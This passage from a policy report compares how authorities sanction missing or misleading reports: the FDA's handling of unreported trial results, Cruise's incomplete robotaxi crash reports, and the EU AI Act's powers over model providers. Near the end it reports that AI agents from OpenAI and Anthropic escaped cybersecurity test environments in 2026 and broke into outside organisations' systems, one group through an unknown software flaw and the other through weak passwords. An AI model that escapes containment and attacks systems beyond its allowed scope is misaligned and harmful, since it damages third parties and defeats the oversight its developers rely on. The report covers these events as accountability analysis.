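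Missing trial results are much easier to detect than hidden incidents, because a registered trial has a completion date and anyone can work out when its results are late. Requiring AI developers to register evaluations before running them would create a similar record.

### From a letter to a daily fine

The FDA normally starts with a letter and can then move to heavier sanctions:

| Step | What happens | Time to comply |
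|---|---|---|
| Preliminary notice | The FDA describes the apparent breach and asks the sponsor to correct it | 30 days |
| Formal notice of noncompliance | The FDA formally finds a breach and posts the notice on its website | 30 days |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the breach continues, before inflation | The daily charge stops once the sponsor complies |
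| Injunction or prosecution | The FDA asks the courts to act | Depends on the court |

The penalty amounts come from Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). The government raises them with inflation every year. The Bennett Institute uses $11,569 a day, the maximum when it launched its tracker in 2018, so the current maximum is higher.

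The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, can also withhold grants from researchers who have not reported results. It marks a breach on the trial's public record and later adds any correction or fine, according to WashU (2021), a university's notice to its researchers. The threat to grants should worry universities, but it depends on a second agency. TranspariMED (2020), which campaigns for trial reporting, says that Joe Biden promised as vice president in 2016 to cut off funding to institutions that broke the law, and that this did not happen.

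In guidance from August 2020, the FDA said it "generally intends to seek" fines if a sponsor does not correct a breach within 30 days of a formal notice, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The word "generally" allows the FDA to decide not to seek a fine.

### How many results are missing

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the Bennett Institute published the best-known study of compliance in *The Lancet* in 2020. They identified 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results for 64 percent of them, and had done so on time for 41 percent.

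The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law and past their deadline. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) notes that a widely used independent tracker put the figure at 21.5 percent. Either figure would be an improvement on the 36 percent missing in the *Lancet* study, though the methods differ and sponsors have had longer to post results from older trials. These figures also count late results as reported, so they understate how often sponsors miss the deadline.

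Much of the problem is probably neglect. Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre when he wrote *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, cites research showing that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres. Large companies usually have departments that handle regulatory deadlines, whereas a university researcher may move to another laboratory and leave a disappointing trial unreported. A reminder may be enough to get that researcher to report, but it is less likely to persuade a company whose share price would fall if it published the results.

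### Letters that work but rarely go out

The FDA's preliminary notices seem to work. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues studied 57 notices that told sponsors about missing information, and found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit it, RAPS reports. Presumably some of these sponsors had been late for years, so the work of filing was not what delayed them.

By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 but only eight formal ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. This suggests, but does not prove, that most sponsors comply after the first letter. The FDA closes some cases without getting any results, for example when the company no longer exists. It can also take a long time to escalate, so some sponsors may be waiting for a formal notice.

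The delays are clear from two FDA lists, FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* and FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, which together give dates for seven of the eight cases:

| Recipient | Preliminary notice | Formal notice | Months between | Response letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 | December 2021 |
| A doctor | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 | December 2021 |
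| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 | May 2022 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 | September 2025 |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 | None listed by July 2026 |

The preliminary notice gives a sponsor 30 days, but even the quickest formal notice came almost nine months later. The FDA says it gives sponsors more time if they are working promptly on the missing results. That is reasonable for a small company with a messy database, but it also means a sponsor risks very little by ignoring the first deadline.

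A sanction's effect on overall compliance depends on how often the authority uses it as well as how well it works when used. The FDA sent 39 preliminary notices in 2023, according to *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm AGG. If each notice concerned one trial and a hypothetical 90 percent of recipients complied, the notices would produce about 35 sets of results a year. In 2026 the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not finished the website's quality review, so 35 is about 1 percent of the backlog. A much weaker reminder to the sponsors of all 3,000 trials would produce as many results if 1.2 percent of them responded.

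The FDA sends so few letters that they also do little to deter sponsors who have not received one. A sponsor that wants to keep its results private can ignore the deadline and file only if a letter arrives. Most sponsors that did this would never receive one, and those that did would pay no penalty if they filed within 30 days. The cure period therefore helps sponsors who forgot to file, but it also lets others delay deliberately without risking a penalty.

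### $120 billion in possible fines

The Bennett Institute's tracker estimates that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines, as The Good Men Project reports. It has collected nothing. For each overdue trial, the tracker assumes that the FDA notified the sponsor the day after the deadline and charged the maximum for every day after a further 30 days:

possible fine = $11,569 × days overdue after the 30-day notice period

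Each overdue trial adds about $4.2 million in possible fines per year of delay, and thousands of trials are overdue. An earlier estimate in UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States* put the total at $62 billion.

The total shows the size of the gap, but the FDA could never have collected that much. With regular enforcement, most sponsors would have posted their results long before owing millions. The daily charge also requires a formal notice, and the FDA has sent very few.

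The cases in the table above give a more realistic estimate of the fines the FDA gave up after sending formal notices. Six of the cases have response letters. If each breach had lasted until the date of that letter, the six sponsors would have been in breach for a combined 984 days after their 30-day cure periods, and fines at $11,569 a day would have come to about $11.4 million. The true figure could be much lower, because a sponsor may have filed well before the date of the letter. Acceleron, for example, blamed a clerical oversight and said it would post its results within the 30 days, according to *Clinical Trials*, an article by the law firm Foley.

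Even $11.4 million is about one ten-thousandth of the tracker's estimate. Most of the gap therefore comes from notices the FDA never sent, rather than fines it waived after sending them. Raising the daily maximum would not help much, because the chance of a fine, q in the inequality p × q × S > G, has been zero so far. A larger fine, S, would add nothing to the expected cost unless sponsors believed the FDA was about to change its practice.

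### Why the FDA holds back

The FDA gave several reasons for its restraint in its 2024 reply. It has limited compliance staff and wants them to work where they can do the most for public health. Staff must check whether the law covers a trial before they write to its sponsor. A large majority of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov appear to fall outside the reporting duty, and the FDA says that no software can reliably pick out the ones that are covered, so staff have to read confidential documents for each trial.

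A fine takes more work because the FDA has to gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove the breach before an administrative judge if the sponsor asks for a hearing. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. The agency also gives priority to trials of unapproved products, arguing that doctors can find fuller information about approved ones on their labels and in its published reviews.

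The FDA says that more than 430 inspections since 2017 found few breaches of the reporting rules. This is hard to reconcile with its later estimate that almost 30 percent of results were missing. Inspectors may have visited unusually careful sponsors, or sponsors may have caught up on their paperwork when they expected a visit.

Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, says the basic duty to register trials and report results is not complex, and that the FDA had more than six years to get enforcement right. UAEM asked the agency to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year until compliance improved. The FDA refused to commit to a number but agreed to publish the letters. Ramachandran, who is also on UAEM's board, said in comments UAEM published that this showed how little the agency had done, since it had sent 131 letters while thousands of trials were in breach.

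The FDA is right that it could not fight thousands of hearings, but a single well-chosen case could make the threat more credible, so the burden of hearings does not explain why it has never fined anyone. A right of appeal does not rule out wide use of fines either, because CMS fined thousands of nursing homes over missing COVID-19 reports and poor infection control, and they could appeal to the same departmental board. But CMS had an easier task because it knew which homes had to report and could check every week whether they had.

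This makes the unclear scope of the trial law the FDA's best excuse, and the government could partly clarify that scope. The Bennett Institute says that the people who run ClinicalTrials.gov know which trials the law covers but do not publish the list. The FDA's account of reading confidential files suggests that this information is less reliable than the institute's claim implies. Congress could instead require sponsors to declare publicly, when they register a trial, whether the reporting duty applies, and let the FDA penalise false declarations. Staff would then have to check only the doubtful cases.

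### A message to 2,200 sponsors

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for the roughly 3,000 trials it had identified. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and were not preliminary notices. The FDA told Undark that it had used broad, automated email to avoid the case-by-case review that formal action requires. In effect, sponsors had to work out for themselves whether the law applied.

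TranspariMED, which had suggested this approach, expected it to bring in hundreds of missing results. Some evidence from Europe supports this. The drug regulator there could not force researchers to report, but it emailed those whose results were missing. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* says that reporting then rose substantially, even for very old trials, and rose most in countries where national regulators had also sent reminders.

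The improvement in Europe may not have lasted or carried over to newer trials. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, has since found that about half of European trials do not report to the current EU database on time, though his study has not been peer-reviewed. DeVito worries that the FDA's mailing will also be a one-off. A single mailing would teach little to sponsors who miss later deadlines.

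Others want the FDA to start imposing fines. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led UAEM's petition, feared that the mailing would be "more symbolic than substantive". Regular emails would probably recover more results per dollar than fines, because so many sponsors are careless. But a company deliberately hiding a bad result already knows the result is overdue, and an email affects its decision only if it expects something worse to follow.

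The FDA has continued to send individual letters, including to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Mezzion may be a better test of whether the agency will go further. More than five months after Mezzion's formal notice, the FDA's table still showed neither a response letter nor a fine.

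## Incomplete crash reports: Cruise and automated vehicles

A crash report can arrive on time and still omit the most important fact, which is harder to spot than an overdue trial result. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), sent two such reports about one crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Four authorities penalised the company within 14 months of the crash.

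### The duty to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. Before the order, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash reports, and they varied between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

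Companies have to report crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. At the time of the Cruise crash, the first report on a serious crash was due within a day, and updates followed at about 10 and 30 days. The current deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025:

| What the company has to report | Deadline |
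|---|---|
| A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag; also one that leads to a tow-away, if an automated driving system was involved | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Most less serious crashes involving automated driving systems | The 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a crash in the first group | The 15th of the month after the company receives it |

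The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The company therefore can't delay the report by investigating first.

A company that does not respond to NHTSA's order on time, fully and truthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the missing answers. Like the IMF, NHTSA applies the same sanctions to missing and false reports, but its order does not set out steps leading up to them.

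Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the 2025 amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties. The longer deadline gives companies more time to establish what happened, but NHTSA may learn of a dangerous fault four days later than before. The order now runs until April 2028. NHTSA has announced plans to propose a permanent rule, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

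NHTSA publishes most of the information it receives, but companies can ask it to keep parts of the written description confidential. Outsiders may therefore not always be able to check this description, which is the part of the form that Cruise left incomplete.

### The crash and the briefings

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled. The woman suffered life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

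The fullest account of what Cruise told the authorities is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not describe GM's internal discussions.

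Cruise knew about the dragging before it briefed any regulator. At 3:45 a.m. a senior engineer told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath, and more than 100 employees had this information before the day's meetings. Preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting describe the movement as the "biggest issue". Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions.

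| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise played a video but did not mention the dragging | 13 October, by its own account |
| CPUC | Cruise described the crash by telephone without mentioning the dragging | 19 October |
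| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | The video played properly, and Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | That afternoon |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise played at their meeting. DMV officials remember it ending when the car first stopped, while most of the Cruise staff who were there remember it playing in full. An examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. The CPUC's analyst also denies Cruise's claim that it offered her the video during the call.

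Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute over the DMV video beside the point, because Cruise should have told the officials in words about the dragging. The meeting with city officials supports this view, because they asked about the movement as soon as they saw it clearly. Officials who missed it on a frozen screen had no reason to ask.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole crash. They wanted to show that another driver had hit the woman first, which was true. But Cruise kept telling reporters that its car had stopped immediately after hitting her, hours after senior staff had learned otherwise.

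### What the written reports left out

NHTSA's order required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know that the vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. He sent his draft for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA meeting that morning. The revisions included changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

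Cruise submitted this first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. In the second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates, although *Forbes* had reported the dragging four days earlier. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in the third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. The firm argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent one regulator the video on the same day. That is a strong argument, but some employees recalled colleagues saying they were lucky that the DMV had not noticed.

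Cruise later accepted a harsher version of events. Prosecutors charged it with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise made its admission in a settlement that avoided a trial, so no court has tested either account. The company could be guilty even if the paralegal acted out of ignorance, because the people who knew about the dragging let him file the report without it.

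### Four authorities, four sanctions

Each authority acted under its own powers:

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Immediate suspension of permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

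The DMV said it suspended the permits because the car's behaviour was unsafe and Cruise had failed to disclose the movement. Cruise could still test cars with human safety drivers, so the exclusion was only partial, but it could no longer offer driverless rides in its home market. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, unsuccessfully asked the DMV's director to resolve the matter another way. To get the permits back, Cruise had to fix the fault and explain in detail why it had not initially shared complete data.

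The DMV had no false report to base its case on. Its form that includes a written description of the crash applied to cars operating under a testing permit, and Cruise concluded that it did not have to file one because its car was operating under a deployment permit. The DMV instead used its general power to suspend a company whose acts or omissions make its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. That power let the DMV act despite the gap in its reporting rules, but a clear duty to file would have made it harder for Cruise to treat disclosure as optional.

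The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public about it. In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and provide more data about collisions. The eventual penalty was $112,500, which works out to $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

NHTSA penalised Cruise for several incomplete reports, including the two about this crash. The consent order, a binding settlement, also requires Cruise to submit regular reports on its operations, meet NHTSA officials every quarter (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*) and produce a corrective action plan (Products Liability Law Reporter). NHTSA notes in the consent order that Cruise checked all its earlier reports under the order and added missing details to four. This check was probably more useful to NHTSA than the penalty, since one known omission led to a search for others.

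In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company meets certain terms. Cruise's agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise must cooperate with investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Officials cited Cruise's timely internal investigation and offer of cooperation, which suggests that admitting the false report still earned the company some leniency.

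### Small fines and a lost business

The three fines totaled $2,112,500, about 0.02 percent of the more than $10 billion GM had invested in Cruise since 2016.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company paused driverless operations nationwide within days (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*) and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned in November, and in December the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. Nobody can say exactly how much of this harm the suspension caused, because Cruise itself chose to pause operations elsewhere and might have made some of the cuts anyway.

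In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. One day's savings, about $2.7 million, would have covered all three fines. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides in San Francisco, where its rival Waymo was carrying passengers.

The sanctions probably made it harder for GM to justify more spending, but they do not fully explain its decision. Cruise had lost more than $2 billion in 2023, and Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable scandal. Koopman (2024), an academic who studies automated vehicle safety, attributes the upheaval at Cruise to its mishandling of the aftermath as well as to the crash.

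### Authorities without a shared ladder

The authorities that penalised Cruise had no shared scale of escalating sanctions, and the heaviest sanction came first. By the time Cruise was fined, it had disclosed the dragging and taken its driverless cars off the road. The fines could serve as a warning to other companies, but they came too late to get the missing facts from Cruise.

The DMV had good reason to move quickly, because other Cruise cars might have dragged a pedestrian the same way. But it did not separate the penalty for hiding the dragging from the response to the fault. Another company cannot tell from the order whether prompt disclosure would have saved the permits. If Cruise would have lost them either way, the suspension gives companies little reason to disclose faults promptly. The DMV could have made its policy clearer by suspending the permits until Cruise fixed the software,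 then adding a fixed period for the failure to disclose.

The CPUC, NHTSA and the prosecutors punished the concealment separately, which makes sense because a company can have a duty to report a crash it did not cause. The police considered the human driver most at fault. A company that expects penalties only for causing harm might conclude that it has little to explain, and Cruise's leaders came close to that view when they concentrated on proving that the human driver was at fault.

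However, the fines were too small to deter a company that expects to lose its permit if it discloses a problem. Suppose that keeping the permit for a few more months is worth $20 million, an invented figure. Even if the company were certain to be caught and to pay $2.1 million in fines, it would still be almost $18 million better off for concealing the problem.

Having several authorities made discovery more likely. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved, so Cruise could not rely on one regulator not knowing while others had the video. But this depended on officials talking to each other. Cruise also faced separate investigations that sometimes covered the same facts, including one that Smart Cities Dive reports was opened by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI developers may face similarly overlapping investigations.

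A shared record of what Cruise had told each authority would have made the differences between its accounts obvious. The authorities could also have agreed which of them would demand the missing facts first and what would happen if Cruise refused.

### Honda and the size of reporting fines

In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay NHTSA $70 million for failing to report safety information, about 47 times what Cruise paid the agency. Half was for leaving out 1,729 claims about deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, and half was for not reporting warranty claims and similar data. Honda blamed data-entry and programming errors and an overly narrow reading of the rules.

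The first half of Honda's fines came to about $20,000 per missing death or injury claim, so Cruise paid far more per omission. But $35 million was then the legal maximum for each series of violations, and NHTSA imposed it on Honda twice. Honda could easily afford the fines, and they did not stop it from selling cars.

Prosecutors have obtained larger penalties when a company concealed a deadly defect. In 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million over a defect it had not disclosed to NHTSA or its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. GM also had to accept an independent monitor to oversee how it reported safety issues.

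NHTSA's current penalties rise much faster when a company hides many incidents than when it hides one. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 24. If each report counted as one violation, the 2025 maximum of $27,874 a day would produce a penalty of about $1.5 million for those 55 days. That happens to match what Cruise paid, though its settlement also covered other reports. At the same rate, one false report left uncorrected would take nearly 14 years to reach the $139 million limit, while 1,729 missing claims would reach it in three days if each counted as a violation.

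This suits a manufacturer with thousands of claims better than a company with a single very serious incident to hide. Honda's omissions also went unpunished for more than a decade because outsiders could not easily see which claims it had received, whereas Cruise's car had recorded the dragging on camera, and city officials watched the video the next day.

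## The EU AI Act's steps against model providers

The European Union has given almost all the powers over the most advanced AI models to one authority, unlike in the Cruise case, where four authorities imposed penalties without a common scale of sanctions. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can question a developer, test its model, fine the developer and ask it to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and by early December 2026 it had only asked questions.

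### What developers have to supply

In the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, and puts it on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the dangers the heavier duties address, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

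Providers of these models have three main information duties:

- They must test their models, partly by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and document the results for the AI Office.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- They must give the Commission access to a model when it decides to evaluate the model itself.

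The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting an incident. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Hacking counts only if it causes one of these harms.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Until then, incidents involving these models may therefore fall outside the duty to report.

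### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific ones. Its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report on each kind of incident:

| What the model led to, or probably led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
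| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Providers have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death, and because an attack may still be under way.

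Each deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A car company will usually hear of a crash from the police or the press, but a developer may be the only one able to trace a break-in to its model. If it monitors its models poorly, the deadline may not start running for months. The Code tries to counter this by having signatories look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers.

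Signatories also write a model report before they release a model, describing the model, the risks they identified, their test results and safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They normally send the report to the AI Office by the release date. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report straight away. Companies generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Unlike a missing incident report, a missing model report is easy to spot, because the release is public.

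Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way. Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account. But missing one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically break the law. If a company reported a cyberattack after six days, the AI Office would have to show that it had delayed unduly, which should be easier if the company had promised to report within five days.

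### From dialogue to recall

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In rough order of severity, the steps are:

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
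| Compliance dialogue | Discuss the provider's risk assessments and safeguards | At any time |
| Information request (Article 91) | Require documents or answers by a set date | To check whether the provider is complying |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, using its own staff or independent experts | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures and commitments (Article 93) | Ask the provider to reduce a risk, or make the provider's own promises binding | For risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious concerns |
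| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After sending preliminary findings and hearing the provider's reply |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Ask the provider to limit access to the model, stop offering it or take it back | When necessary and appropriate |

A provider can propose a remedy, and the Commission can make it binding. Such commitments could work like the dated lists of actions that the IMF gave Argentina. Securing them is quicker than arguing about a fine, but the Commission needs enough information of its own to judge whether the remedy would fix the problem.

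The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine. The Commission can impose one on a provider that, deliberately or through negligence:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- does not carry out a measure under Article 93; or
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The maximum penalty is therefore the same for hiding a failure as for the failure itself. Unlike Cruise's fines, it is high enough that a penalty could exceed what a company might lose by admitting a fault.

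The 3 percent limit is the higher one for companies with annual turnover above €500 million. A hypothetical developer with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The calculation uses the previous financial year, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If the same developer's turnover tripled to €120 billion in the year of the fine, the maximum would still be €1.2 billion, or 1 percent of that year's turnover.

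Article 93 lets the Commission request, rather than order, a recall, which appears to be the most severe step. If the provider refuses, Article 101 provides for a fine. A company that expects to earn more from the model than the fine could in theory keep selling it, though it would risk further action and damage to its reputation with European customers.

Withdrawing one model is also less severe than exclusion, because the provider can still sell its others. This makes the sanction easier to use, as with ICCAT's ban on keeping a single species. However, developers often earn much of their income from their newest model, and other businesses may have built products on it. The Commission would have to consider those businesses before asking for a withdrawal over a missing document.

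### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out its procedures, allows it to use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. For such measures, it needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that appears justified at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

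This answers Baldwin and Black's objection that a regulator working its way up a ladder of sanctions may act too late to prevent a catastrophe. But it may be hard to use against a company that simply withholds information, because the Commission would need some evidence of serious danger, and that evidence might be in the withheld report.

A provider could also challenge the legal basis for interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act, one on evaluations and one authorising detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Keeping a model off the market before any such proceedings begin arguably goes beyond both. The regulation also sets no maximum length for an interim measure. No court has ruled on whether such measures are lawful, and the first provider to face one would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

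The Commission has unusually broad rights of access when it evaluates a model. It can ask for the model's source code and its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running, and ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. Its decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

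A provider can limit what outsiders find by showing them only the finished product. With the weights, evaluators can test a model without its usual safeguards. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot work out what they are looking for and prepare its answers.

Such access creates a security risk, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without restrictions. Outside experts must therefore follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission also checks for links between each expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may rule out many of the people who know most about testing these models, because the developers already employ or pay them.

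Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can ask for more time. It can see every document the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and experts working for the provider can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, as long as they do not show it to their client.

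Some less prominent rules in the regulation make concealment riskier. The Commission can reopen a case if it closed it on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It generally has five years to impose a fine, but if a breach continues, that period starts only when the breach ends, so a company that hides an incident cannot count on being safe from a fine after five years.

### No daily charge for withholding information

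The Act appears to give the Commission no power to impose a continuing penalty on model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a continuing penalty, once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, but it does not authorise such a payment or give a rate. The procedural regulation also mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits, but does not create them either.

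The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines, does have a daily penalty. If a platform refuses a formal order to supply information, the Commission can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. It can also impose a one-off fine of up to 1 percent of annual turnover for failing to reply to such an order, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Breaches of the main rules carry fines of up to 6 percent.

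| | AI Act, model providers | Digital Services Act, large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for withholding or misleading information | 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million | 1 percent of annual turnover |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million | 6 percent of annual turnover |
| Daily charge until the company complies | None | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |

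At the maximum rates, the daily charge would take 219 days to equal the AI Act's 3 percent fine, because 0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05 = 219. A company therefore faces a larger loss at first under the AI Act, but the fine is harder to use. The Commission would have to complete a procedure before imposing it, and would probably not want to fine a company close to the maximum for a reply two weeks late. A daily charge suits that situation better because it starts small and the company can stop it by answering.

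The length of a breach affects the size of an AI Act fine, so a company has some reason not to delay. But the company cannot work out how much another week's delay would add to the fine, whereas a nursing home could under the American COVID-19 reporting rule. Once the company has paid, the fine gives it no further reason to hand over the documents unless the Commission starts new proceedings.

The Digital Services Act's wider range of sanctions has not made enforcement quick. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to its public data. The Commission had opened the case almost two years earlier.

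### Agents that broke into other companies

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first test of the AI Act's powers. Both involved AI agents, models that use software and other tools to carry out tasks on their own.

In mid-July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed environment for cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

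At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation, but a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave them access to the real internet. KultureGeek reports that the models used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

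### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

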